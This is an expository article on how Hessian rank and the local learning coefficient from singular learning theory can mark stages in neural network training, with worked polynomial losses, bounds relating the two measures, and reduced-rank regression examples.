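# Hessian Rank and the Local Learning Coefficient as Markers of Training Stages

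## Hessian rank, the local learning coefficient and training stages

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Progress is often uneven. The error may stay level for thousands of steps and then drop, and sometimes the network's internal workings change while the error barely moves. To find such changes without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers have studied the geometry of the loss, which is the shape of the error as a function of the weights.

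Two numbers summarise how flat the loss landscape is around the current weights. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss has second-order curvature. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory, also depends on how the loss behaves in directions without second-order curvature. Both are candidate markers of training stages.

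### The loss and its Hessian

The vector w lists the network's d weights, and the loss L(w) is the network's average error over the data. A local minimum is a setting w₀ of the weights where no nearby setting has lower loss. The slope of the loss there is zero in every direction, so minima with the same loss differ only in how the loss rises as the weights move away.

For a network with d weights, the Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. At a local minimum, no eigenvalue is negative, and a small step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h changes the loss by ½ht², plus terms in t³ and higher powers. The Hessian rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Directions with eigenvalue zero are called flat, so a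 network with 100 weights and a Hessian of rank 60 has 40 independent flat directions. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, treat the rank as an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the loss changes substantially near the minimum.

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and its largest eigenvalue both measure how sharply the loss curves. They are easy to confuse with the rank, but doubling every eigenvalue doubles both and leaves the rank unchanged.

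The loss of a neural network usually has flat directions, because many different weights compute the same function. For example, a hidden unit combines its inputs using incoming weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the output, so the loss is constant in those directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the general situation, in which the best weights form a curve or surface instead of a point and the Hessian is degenerate everywhere on it.

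A zero Hessian eigenvalue does not guarantee that the loss is constant along that direction, because the loss may still rise through a higher-order term. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from this. For a single weight w with loss w⁴, the second derivative, 12w², is zero at w = 0, yet the loss rises on both sides and w = 0 is the only minimum. (The leading term cannot be cubic at a minimum, since the loss would then fall on one side.) At w = 0, the Hessian rank is 1 for the loss w², 0 for w⁴, and 0 for a loss that does not depend on w. Higher-order degeneracy refers to both kinds of flat direction, those along which the loss rises as a fourth or higher power and those along which it does not rise.

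The exact rank of the Hessian can also be hard to determine in practice. Muta and Imaizumi found that in small networks with a smooth activation function, the eigenvalues decay gradually towards zero with no clear gap, so any count depends on the chosen threshold.

### Flatness as a volume

The LLC uses volumes instead of derivatives. Given a small ball around a local minimum w₀, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. This volume normally shrinks as ε goes to zero, and the LLC measures how fast.

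For a model with one weight w and loss w², the weights with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001 these lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the range of nearly optimal weights is ten times as wide under w⁴. If the loss does not depend on w, the set contains every allowed weight at any tolerance, so the exponent is 0. The exponents 1/2, 1/4 and 0 distinguish all three losses, whereas the Hessian rank at w = 0 is 1 for w² and 0 for the other two.

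Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, found the general law, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, also known as the local real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The law requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU activations generally do not meet this condition because ReLU has a kink at zero.

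Levine illustrates the multiplicity with the loss a²b², which is zero on both coordinate axes. The nearly optimal weights form a strip around each axis, and the strip around the a-axis has half-width √ε/a at distance a from the origin. Integrating this width along the axis produces a logarithm, so the total area is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When m = 1, the law has no logarithm and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

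Suppose all d directions are quadratic, with eigenvalues h₁ to h_d. The set of nearly optimal weights is then an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of the half-axes, which is ε^(d/2) times a factor that depends on the eigenvalues. So λ = d/2, which is also a basic lemma in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026). Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ and a completely unused one contributes nothing, so 2λ can be read as an effective parameter count. This count need not be a whole number, because a separate quartic direction adds 1/4 to λ, or half a parameter.

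*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) warns against picturing a low LLC as a wide basin. Dividing every eigenvalue of a quadratic bowl by 100 makes the bowl much wider but changes only the constant c, leaving λ at d/2. Lau and colleagues offer a better intuition based on information. Halving an already small tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller set takes about λ more bits. With ten quadratic directions, λ is 5, so the volume falls to 1/32 of its previous value and specifying the smaller set takes five more bits.

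If every direction is either quadratic or entirely unused, the Hessian rank equals 2λ and the two measures carry the same information. Muta and Imaizumi prove that, for analytic losses in general, the rank is at most 2λ. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates around the minimum leaves both numbers unchanged, but rescaling a weight can change the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue.

### Why a stage might change the count

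A training stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change dominates, and a stage boundary is the step at which another kind takes over. Hoogland and colleagues studied the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. Over the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one alone. It then learned common short sequences until step 6,500, and later formed a circuit that helps it continue patterns from earlier in the text.

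Counting degenerate directions might reveal such stages without requiring anyone to know which behaviour to test, as behavioural tests do. For example, suppose the hidden unit above has three incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, so the incoming weights are three flat directions. If training brings the unit into use, changes in its incoming weights start to alter the output, and the loss begins to curve along up to three of those directions. If the curvature is purely quadratic, the Hessian rank rises by up to 3 and λ by up to 3/2. Both fall again if some weights later become irrelevant.

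The loss doesn't have to change much while this happens. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a second, smaller transformer to solve regression problems. Over one stretch of 194,000 steps, its test loss fell by only 0.05 while its estimated LLC fell by 44.1.

Hoogland and colleagues place their stage boundaries at plateaus of the estimated LLC, where its curve briefly levels off, so the boundaries line up with the LLC by construction. The boundaries are evidence about learning only if independent measurements of the network's behaviour and structure also change from stage to stage, which is why the team took such measurements too. Both definitions also assume a local minimum, whereas the weights in the middle of training are usually still moving towards one.

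### Free energy and a switch between two minima

Singular learning theory gives a more specific reason to expect λ to change in jumps. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, in which learning produces a probability distribution over all possible weights. Given a prior distribution φ(w), the posterior distribution after n examples is proportional to exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w), where Lₙ is the average loss (negative log-likelihood) on those examples. The probability of weights that fit the data badly therefore falls exponentially with n.

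The free energy of a region W of weight space is

Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W.

A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, and if the free energies of two regions differ by F, their probabilities differ by a factor of e^F. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that, because this relationship is exponential, the region with the lowest free energy holds nearly all of the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits free energy into the expected total training loss under the posterior, which measures poor fit, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures specificity.

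For a small region around a local minimum w₀, Watanabe's free-energy formula gives, for large n,

Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n,

with natural logarithms. The omitted terms are −(m−1)·log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows and includes the effect of the prior. The λ in this formula is the exponent from the volume law, and a rough argument shows why. After n examples, most of the posterior near w₀ lies on weights whose excess loss is at most about 1/n, since the exponential suppresses the others. The volume of that set is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ·log n. For a quadratic bowl the term is (d/2)·log n, which makes the price of each parameter half of log n.

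The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so the loss term carries more weight as data accumulate. In a hypothetical example, minimum A has loss 0.30 and λ = 10, while minimum B has loss 0.25 and λ = 30, so B fits better but A is simpler.

| Examples n | Free energy at A | Free energy at B | More posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369.1 | 457.2 | A |
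| 3,000 | 980.1 | 990.2 | A |
| 3,500 | 1,131.6 | 1,119.8 | B |
| 10,000 | 3,092.1 | 2,776.3 | B |

The crossing occurs where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 20/0.05 = 400, which gives n ≈ 3,230. The odds change abruptly, from about 25,000 to one in favour of A at 3,000 examples to about 130,000 to one in favour of B at 3,500. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for agents that learn from rewards, with the shortfall in reward replacing the loss. The researchers caution that the condition ignores the smaller terms and that a different prior can delay or remove the switch. Both points also apply to the invented numbers.

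### From Bayesian inference to gradient training

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian inference as the amount of data grows, so it applies to networks that learn by gradient descent only by analogy. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable for such networks, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes, and practitioners use stochastic gradient descent instead. Stochastic gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights along a path without comparing the volumes of distant regions, so a better minimum elsewhere affects it only if the path leads there.

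There are ways to match the two processes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhoods along a training path as if they were the competing regions of a Bayesian model. Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of examples that have influenced the weights so far, which is the batch size times the number of steps. They also discuss Chen and colleagues' 2023 Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that a corresponding switch of the posterior underlies each sudden transition in training. None of this is a derivation, and Elliott and colleagues write that the relation between the posterior and the endpoints of gradient descent still lacks a formal characterisation. Levine lists this as a central open question.

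The analogy predicts that the LLC should typically rise when the loss drops sharply, which experiments can check. It fits less well with the period in which the regression transformer's estimated LLC fell by 44.1. A lower λ at constant loss reduces the free energy, so the formula allows such a fall, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem. The formula is a good reason to track λ during training, but it gives little support for interpreting any particular rise as a Bayesian switch.

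### Three open questions about the two measures

Hessian rank and the local learning coefficient agree when, in every direction, the loss is either quadratic or does not depend on the weights. They disagree for the one-weight loss w⁴. Models with more than one weight are needed to find out how far apart the two measures can be and whether real networks pass through minima of this kind.

The disagreement between the Hessian rank and the LLC may not matter for finding stages, because a marker only has to change at the right steps, and two measures with quite different values can still rise and fall together. In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue did not show the clear boundaries that the estimated LLC showed, but that comparison did not include the Hessian rank.

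The full Hessian of a network with 3 million weights has nine trillion entries, so its rank has to be approximated, with a threshold for which eigenvalues count as nonzero. Estimating the LLC means sampling weights near each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Hoogland and colleagues say each estimate needs roughly 100 to 10,000 samples, each taking about as much compute as a training step. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings.

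## Losses with two or three parameters, where both measures are exact

For a simple polynomial loss, we can work out both the Hessian rank and the LLC by hand, without a threshold or sampling. Each example below has its minimum at the origin, where the loss is zero. Hoogland and colleagues give the LLC for all five losses in the table.

| Loss | Number of weights | Hessian rank | LLC (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
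| x² + y² + z² | 3 | 3 | 3/2 |
| x² + y², with z unused | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ + z⁴ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The Hessian rank at the origin equals the number of squared terms, because higher-order terms have zero second derivatives there. The LLCs are calculated from the volumes of low-loss regions. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, so the first two losses have LLCs of 3/2 and 1.

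For the loss x² + y⁴ + z⁴, we can rescale the weights as x = ε^(1/2)·X, y = ε^(1/4)·Y and z = ε^(1/4)·Z. The loss is then below ε exactly when X² + Y⁴ + Z⁴ < 1, a region that does not depend on ε. The volume in the original weights is therefore a constant times ε^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4), so λ = 1. In general, when each weight appears only in its own term, a weight raised to the power k adds 1/k to λ, which gives λ = 1/2 for x⁴ + y⁴.

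The second and third losses have the same λ but different ranks. With a fourth weight s, a loss with lower rank can have a higher λ. The loss x² + y² has rank 2 and λ = 1, while x² + y⁴ + z⁴ + s⁴ has rank 1 and λ = 5/4. So a fall in Hessian rank does not imply a fall in the LLC.

For the product x²y⁴, let x and y range between −1 and 1. The nearly optimal weights lie mostly in a strip around the x-axis, with half-width ε^(1/4)/|x|^(1/2), or 1 where that is smaller. Integrating the width gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

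This last loss comes from a very small neural network that Graziani (2026) studies in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. The network has an incoming weight a, an activation that raises its input to the power k, and an outgoing weight b. With k = 2, it turns an input s into b·a²·s². If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to b²a⁴, which is x²y⁴ with x = b and y = a. For general k, Graziani finds λ = 1/(2k) for the zero function and λ = 1/2 for any nonzero function that the network can represent.

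Products of powers matter because suitable changes of coordinates reduce every analytic loss to them, as Hironaka proved in 1964. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule. If the loss contains a coordinate to the power k, and the change of coordinates scales volumes by that coordinate to the power h, the coordinate's ratio is (h + 1)/k. The LLC is the smallest such ratio. For example, substituting x = u and y = uv turns x⁴ + y⁴ into u⁴(1 + v⁴) and scales areas by |u|. Since 1 + v⁴ is never zero, only u contributes a ratio. It has h = 1 and k = 4, so λ = 2/4 = 1/2, as before.

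Even together, the rank and λ do not determine the shape of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also list (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴, which behaves near the origin like the eighth power of the distance. The nearly optimal weights fill a disc of radius about ε^(1/8), so λ = 1/4 and the rank is 0, exactly as for x²y⁴. But this loss has an isolated minimum at the origin, while x²y⁴ is zero along both axes.

### Splitting off the quadratic directions

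Most losses do not come with their quadratic and higher-order parts in separate terms. The splitting lemma, a standard result that Muta and Imaizumi use to compare the two measures, says that a change of coordinates can always separate them. Suppose the Hessian has rank r at a local minimum w₀ of a loss with d weights. Then there are coordinates u₁ to u_r and v₁ to v_(d−r) near w₀ in which

L = L(w₀) + u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v).

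The function R is the higher-order residual. It is never negative near the minimum, and at the minimum its value and its first and second derivatives are all zero.

The proof starts by rotating the axes so that the u directions are those with positive curvature. For each v close to its value at the minimum, exactly one nearby value of u gives the lowest loss, because the loss curves upwards in every u direction. By the implicit function theorem, this value varies smoothly with v, and the lowest points form the floor of a valley. When u is measured from the floor, the loss has no first-order term in u, so the loss above the floor is a quadratic expression in u. The matrix of its coefficients changes slightly from place to place but stays positive definite near the minimum, so rescaling u by the square root of this matrix turns the expression into a sum of squares. R(v) is the height of the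 valley floor above the minimum.

The valley floor can be curved, so following the loss along straight lines can give the wrong λ. The loss (x − y²)², whose Hessian has rank 1, is zero everywhere on the curve x = y². That curve is the valley floor, so R = 0 and λ = 1/2. Along the y-axis, however, the loss equals y⁴, which would suggest a quartic direction and λ = 3/4. If the loss is instead (x − y²)² + y⁴, the floor rises, with R(y) = y⁴, and λ is 3/4.

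Dropping small terms can cause the opposite error. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives the example (x + y)² + y⁴. The quadratic part is zero along the line x = −y, where only y⁴ is left. Dropping y⁴ lowers λ from 3/4 to 1/2.

### Why the rank is at most 2λ

Muta and Imaizumi's inequality follows from this split of the loss. Since R is never negative, weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum must satisfy u₁² + … + u_r² < ε. The region where this holds has volume proportional to ε^(r/2) and contains all of those weights, so their volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2). Hence λ ≥ r/2, or equivalently r ≤ 2λ.

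An integral gives the exact difference. The Laplace integral is

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−n·(L(w) − L(w₀))) dw,

taken over a small region around the minimum. It decreases as n^(−λ), apart from powers of log n. In the split coordinates, the exponential of a sum becomes a product, and the integral factorizes:

∫ exp(−n·(u₁² + … + u_r²)) du × ∫ exp(−n·R(v)) dv.

(The change of coordinates also introduces a volume factor, but near the minimum this lies between two positive constants, so it cannot alter the exponent.) The first integral is Gaussian and proportional to n^(−r/2). The second decreases as n^(−λ_R), where λ_R is the LLC of the residual. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so

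λ = r/2 + λ_R.

Lin proves the same addition rule for any two losses that depend on separate sets of weights.

The residual therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two measures, 2λ − r = 2λ_R. The difference is zero only if R is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum, and the minima then form a smooth surface with d − r dimensions. For x² + y⁴ + z⁴, the residual is y⁴ + z⁴, which contributes 1/2 of the total λ = 1. For x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴, the residual is the entire loss. Muta and Imaizumi also found a nonzero difference in reduced-rank regression, a model with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity.

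When the LLC differs from half the rank, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats the LLC as the measure of how freely the weights can change.

### How much the rank leaves open

The residual can add only a limited amount, because its leading term is at least fourth order. The splitting lemma rules out constant, linear and quadratic terms, and a leading cubic term is impossible at a minimum, as in the one-weight case. So R(v) is at most a constant times |v|⁴ close to the minimum.

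This limits λ_R. A larger loss leaves a smaller set of nearly optimal weights, so λ_R is at most the LLC of |v|⁴. The loss |v|⁴ is below ε inside a ball of radius ε^(1/4) in d − r dimensions, whose volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). Combining this with the lower bound gives

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, proves the upper bound differently, by rescaling the curved directions by n^(1/2) and the flat ones by n^(1/4) inside the Laplace integral. His first version of the bound had 3 instead of 4 in the denominator, and Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out the improvement. Bushnaq had not found the bound in the literature, but Lin's work already contains it for losses that are sums of squares.

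λ equals its lower limit, r/2, if every flat direction is unused, and its upper limit if the loss is quartic in every flat direction, as in x² + y⁴ + z⁴. For the loss x²y⁴, λ = 1/4, which lies between the limits of 0 and 1/2.

Bushnaq sees the bounds as a defence of the Hessian. Each zero eigenvalue leaves an uncertainty of only 1/4 in λ, although introductions to singular learning theory often stress that second derivatives are not enough to measure volumes. If a model has 100 weights and a Hessian of rank 96, λ must lie between 48 and 49. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues, which requires only standard linear algebra, then gives λ to within about 2 per cent.

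This defence is much weaker when many eigenvalues are zero. With 100 weights and a Hessian of rank 10, λ can be anywhere from 5 to 27.5. Neural networks often have many flat directions, so the Hessian's rank may not narrow down λ much.

Changes in λ are also hard to infer from the rank. Suppose the rank rises from r₀ to r₁ between two minima of the same network. The bounds guarantee a rise in λ only if r₁/2 exceeds r₀/2 + (d − r₀)/4, that is, only if more than half of the zero eigenvalues disappear. For a network with 3 million weights and an initial rank of 1 million, the rank would have to pass 2 million. A smaller rise in rank may well come with a rise in λ, but the bounds do not guarantee it.

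If g of the flat directions come from symmetries that leave the loss unchanged, they add nothing to λ, and the upper bound falls by g/4. Graziani uses this for networks with polynomial activations. He takes d to be the number of weights minus the dimension of the symmetries, and obtains λ ≤ (d + r)/4 for weight settings without inactive or redundant units. If r = d at every weight setting that computes the correct function, λ equals d/2 and the two measures agree.

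A nearby minimum may also be easier to analyse. The LLC at a point is no greater than the LLC at equally good minima arbitrarily close to it. For x²y⁴, the loss around a nearby point on the x-axis behaves like y⁴, which has λ = 1/4. The LLC at the origin is therefore at most 1/4, a tighter bound than the 1/2 that the rank gives. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) develops this approach for statistical models.

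Bushnaq suggests using higher-order terms of the power series. If the third- and fourth-order terms in the flat directions also vanish, (d − r)/4 could become (d − r)/6. He has early results of this kind only under special conditions, and the arrays of higher derivatives take a lot of computing resources to handle in a large network.

### Two transitions as a coefficient goes to zero

Shrinking one coefficient of the loss can model a change during training. In the loss x² + ay² + y⁴, with a positive, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 2a, so its rank is 2, and λ = 1. When a reaches zero, only x² and y⁴ remain, so the rank drops to 1 and λ drops to 3/4.

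The loss x² + ay⁴ + y⁶ has no second-order curvature in the y direction at the origin, so the Hessian there has rank 1 whether a is positive or zero. But λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 for positive a and drops to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 at a = 0.

| Loss | Rank for a > 0 | Rank at a = 0 | λ for a > 0 | λ at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + ay² + y⁴ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x² + ay⁴ + y⁶ | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

For x² + ay⁴ + y⁶, the Hessian at the minimum has eigenvalues 2 and 0 for every value of a, so no statistic computed from it, including the trace and the largest eigenvalue, can reveal the transition. λ changes by only 1/12. The change is larger for x² + ay⁴, where λ falls from 3/4 to 1/2 at a = 0 because the loss no longer depends on y. The Hessian again stays the same.

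Such transitions could add up in a large network. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, the estimated LLC fell by 44.1 over one stretch of training. If that estimate were exact, the fall could come from about 88 quadratic directions becoming unused, which would lower the Hessian rank by the same number. It could also come from about 176 quartic directions becoming unused, which would not change the rank. Measuring both the rank and the LLC could in principle distinguish these two explanations.

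The exact values jump at a = 0, but the shape of the loss changes gradually. In x² + ay² + y⁴ with a = 0.01, the quadratic term in y is larger than the quartic one only for |y| below 0.1. In that range, the two terms together add less than 0.0002 to the loss. At tolerances far above that level, the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks with the tolerance almost as it does at a = 0. For x² + ay⁴ + y⁶ with the same a, the corresponding level is 0.000002. A measurement at a finite tolerance would therefore show a smooth decline in λ, beginning before a reaches zero. The Hessian eigenvalue 2a in the first loss also falls gradually to zero, so in practice the step at which the rank drops depends on the threshold for treating an eigenvalue as zero.

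The drop may also be brief. If a continues below zero in x² + ay² + y⁴, the origin stops being a minimum and two new minima appear at y = ±√(|a|/2). The curvature in the y direction there is 4|a|, so the rank returns to 2 and λ to 1. The drop lasts only if the coefficient stays at zero, as it does when a symmetry or an unused unit keeps the loss constant.

### Which measures depend on the coordinates

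A marker of learning should preferably not depend on the coordinates used to describe the network's weights, such as the units in which one weight is measured. Suppose a smooth change of coordinates, with a smooth inverse, has the matrix J of first derivatives at the minimum. By the chain rule, the Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, plus terms proportional to the slope of the loss, which is zero at a minimum. Because J is invertible, JᵀHJ has the same rank as H, though usually different eigenvalues.

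The argument for λ uses volumes. Near the minimum, the change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can affect the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent λ.

The trace of the Hessian can change even when the network's function does not, as in the loss (ab − 1)². This loss arises when a network with two weights in sequence and no activation function learns to reproduce its input. Its minima form the curve ab = 1, and at the point a = t, b = 1/t the only nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is 2(t² + 1/t²). This is 4 at t = 1 and about 200 at t = 10. Moving from the first point to the second increases the trace and the largest eigenvalue about fiftyfold, while the rank stays at 1 and λ stays at 1/2. Muta and Imaizumi cite earlier work showing that reparameterization can arbitrarily change flatness measures based on Hessian eigenvalues, and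 they present the LLC as a flatness measure without this weakness.

The invariance holds only when the change of coordinates and its inverse are both smooth. Substituting x = u³ turns x² into u⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. The substitution is smooth, but its inverse, a cube root, has infinite slope at zero.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve the Hessian rank only at points where the slope is zero. The loss L = x has no curvature, but substituting x = u + u² gives a second derivative of 2 with respect to u, so the rank at the origin changes from 0 to 1. This matters for checkpoints in the middle of training, where the slope is rarely zero. Even at zero slope, the guarantee covers only the exact rank. A count of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold can change, because rescaling a weight can move an eigenvalue across the threshold.

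## Linear networks that learn one direction at a time

Reduced-rank regression is a small neural network that learns in stages, and we can still calculate its Hessian rank and its LLC exactly. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix V to get the hidden values, and multiplies those by a matrix U to get the output UVx. It has no nonlinear activation. The goal is to match a target matrix T. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the expected squared error is

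L = ‖UV − T‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of UV − T. The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, and the rank of UV cannot exceed the number of hidden units, which explains the model's name. The examples here use sizes from an experiment by Muta and Imaizumi: 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs. V then has 6 weights and U has 20, or 26 in all.

### Why the components arrive in sequence

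The singular value decomposition of T is a sum of components. Each component links one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, and the number of components is the rank of T. Suppose T has two components, with strengths 4 and 1, and training starts from very small random weights.

At first the product UV is negligible next to T. Gradient descent with very small steps then follows dU/dt ≈ 2TVᵀ and dV/dt ≈ 2UᵀT, so the weights along a component of strength s grow like e^(2st). Growth is fastest along the strongest component, so the weights align with it.

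Once the weights line up with the components, each component has its own outgoing weight u and incoming weight v, and adds (uv − s)² to the loss. If u = v, the strength learned so far, c = uv, obeys

dc/dt = 4c(s − c).

This is logistic growth, which is slow while c is tiny, then fast, and levels off at s. Starting from c = 0.001, the component of strength 4 reaches half its final value at t = 0.52, and the component of strength 1 does so at t = 1.73. The loss starts near 4² + 1² = 17, drops to a plateau near 1, and finally drops to 0. From about t = 0.66 to t = 1.18, the network has learned over 90 per cent of the first component and under 10 per cent of the second. (Two components of equal strength would arrive together.)

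The assumption u = v is reasonable for small starting weights because the two gradient equations imply that UᵀU − VVᵀ stays constant during training. Any mismatch between incoming and outgoing weights therefore stays as small as it was at the start. A solution with UᵀU = VVᵀ is called balanced, and its U and V have the same rank.

### Three minima that compute the same function

Muta and Imaizumi compare three minima for a target of rank 1 and strength 1. In each, only the first hidden unit contributes to the output. The second unit has outgoing weights but no incoming ones in one minimum, incoming weights but no outgoing ones in another, and neither in the third.

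Muta and Imaizumi plot the Hessian eigenvalues, but the rank also follows from a short calculation. If U changes by a small matrix A and V by a small matrix B, the error becomes AV + UB to first order, because UV = T at the minimum. The loss is the squared size of this matrix, so the Hessian rank is the number of independent matrices of the form AV + UB.

Let p be the rank of U and q the rank of V. The matrices AV have 10q independent directions, one set of q for each output, and the matrices UB have 3p, one set of p for each input. The two families share pq directions, so

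Hessian rank = 10q + 3p − pq.

| Second hidden unit | Rank of U | Rank of V | Hessian rank | LLC (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights only | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Incoming weights only | 1 | 2 | 21 | 21/2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 12 | 7 |

In the first two rows the rank is exactly 2λ, so the higher-order residual is zero. In the last row, 2λ exceeds the rank by 2. The 12 curved directions contribute 6 to λ, and the residual contributes the other 1. The flat directions include 9 outgoing weights of the second unit, a, and 2 of its incoming weights, b. (Small changes in the first unit can compensate for the second unit's remaining two weights.) In suitable coordinates the residual behaves like |a|²|b|², which is positive only when both a and b are nonzero.

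When a loss is the product of two losses with separate weights, its LLC is the smaller of their two LLCs. Here |a|² has λ = 9/2 and |b|² has λ = 1, so the residual contributes 1 and the total is 7. Most of the low-loss weights lie near b = 0, because keeping two weights small is much less restrictive than keeping nine small.

The first and last minima have the same LLC but different Hessian ranks, and a path of equally good minima connects them. Along this path, the second unit has a single outgoing weight t and no incoming weights, so the network computes the same function for every t. When t is not zero, the Hessian rank is 14, and two of the eigenvalues are 2t². At t = 0 those two eigenvalues vanish and the rank falls to 12. The LLC is 7 along the whole path. So the rank can change while the LLC stays constant, the reverse of what happened with the loss x² + ay⁴ + y⁶.

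It is debatable whether such a change counts as a stage. The unit contributes nothing to the output before or after it, and the loss is constant. But the change affects what the network can learn next, because a small change in the second unit's incoming weights alters the output only when t ≠ 0. Gradient descent on L alone would not move along this path, since the gradient is zero everywhere on it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would shrink t towards zero. The number of eigenvalues above 0.01 would then drop when t falls below about 0.07.

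If the second unit instead has one incoming weight t and no outgoing weights, nine Hessian eigenvalues vanish as t goes to zero. At t = 0, the rank falls from 21 to 12 and the LLC falls from 21/2 to 7.

### Counting the learned components

We can follow the network through training by looking at the balanced solutions for targets with zero, one and then two components. For k components, the rank formula with p = q = k gives k(13 − k). This agrees with the rank of the Fisher information matrix listed for linear networks in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026). The Fisher matrix measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's predictions, and it equals the Hessian at a perfect fit when the loss is a negative log-likelihood.

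Muta and Imaizumi's formula for balanced solutions gives the LLC.

| Components in the target | Half the Hessian rank | LLC (λ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Half the Hessian rank rises by 6 at the first step and by 5 at the second, while the LLC rises by 4 at each, so either measure would mark the two stage boundaries.

The difference comes from idle hidden units, which the network does not yet use. Near the point where all weights are zero, the loss is ‖UV‖², which has no quadratic terms, so the Hessian rank there is 0. The LLC is 3 because the largest set of nearby solutions has V = 0, which fixes six weights and leaves U free. With k components learned, 2 − k units are idle, and each has 3 − k incoming weights that the learned components cannot absorb. These weights contribute (2 − k)(3 − k)/2 to the LLC, which is 3, 1 and 0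 for k = 0, 1 and 2. Because the LLC already includes this contribution, it rises by less than half the increase in rank when the network starts using the idle units.

Once the network uses both units, U and V have rank 2 at every solution, and the two measures agree. The Hessian rank is 22, the largest this network allows, and λ is half of that, 11. Graziani describes the same case for polynomial networks, where the Hessian has the largest possible rank at every solution.

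### The plateaus are saddle points

Each row of the last table is for a target that contains only the components learned so far. In real training, the target has both components from the start, and the plateaus occur at saddle points of the loss, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

Take the plateau on which the network has learned the component of strength 4 but not the one of strength 1. The second unit's weights u and v contribute

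(uv − 1)² = 1 − 2uv + u²v².

The term −2uv gives the Hessian an eigenvalue of −2 along u = v and one of +2 along u = −v. The network escapes the plateau along u = v, the direction with the negative eigenvalue, and learns the second component.

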